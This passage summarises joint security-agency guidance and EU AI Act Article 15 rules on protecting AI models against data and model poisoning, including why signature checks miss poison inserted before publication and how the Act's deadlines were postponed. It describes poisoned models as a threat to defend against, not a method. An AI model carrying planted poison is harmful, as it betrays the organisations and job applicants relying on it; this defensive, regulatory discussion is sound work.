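In joint guidance from October 2025, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and the UK advise organisations to use both provenance checks and testing. They recommend checking hashes and signatures, choosing file formats that cannot run code, and keeping a register of approved model versions. They also advise verifying and testing each new version before approving it, which is the check needed for a late template change. They warn that verifying data against its source does not reveal changes made before publication. The guidance is not binding and sets no minimum detection rate.

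The EU's AI Act imposes a legal duty to guard against poisoning, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. Paragraph 5 of the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). Checking signatures could be one such measure, but it would not detect poison that was already in the model when the publisher signed it. Article 15 sets no required detection rate or response time.

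These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review says those products include medical devices and machinery. A company that builds a hiring tool on a downloaded model therefore has about another year before Article 15 requires it to protect the tool against poisoning.
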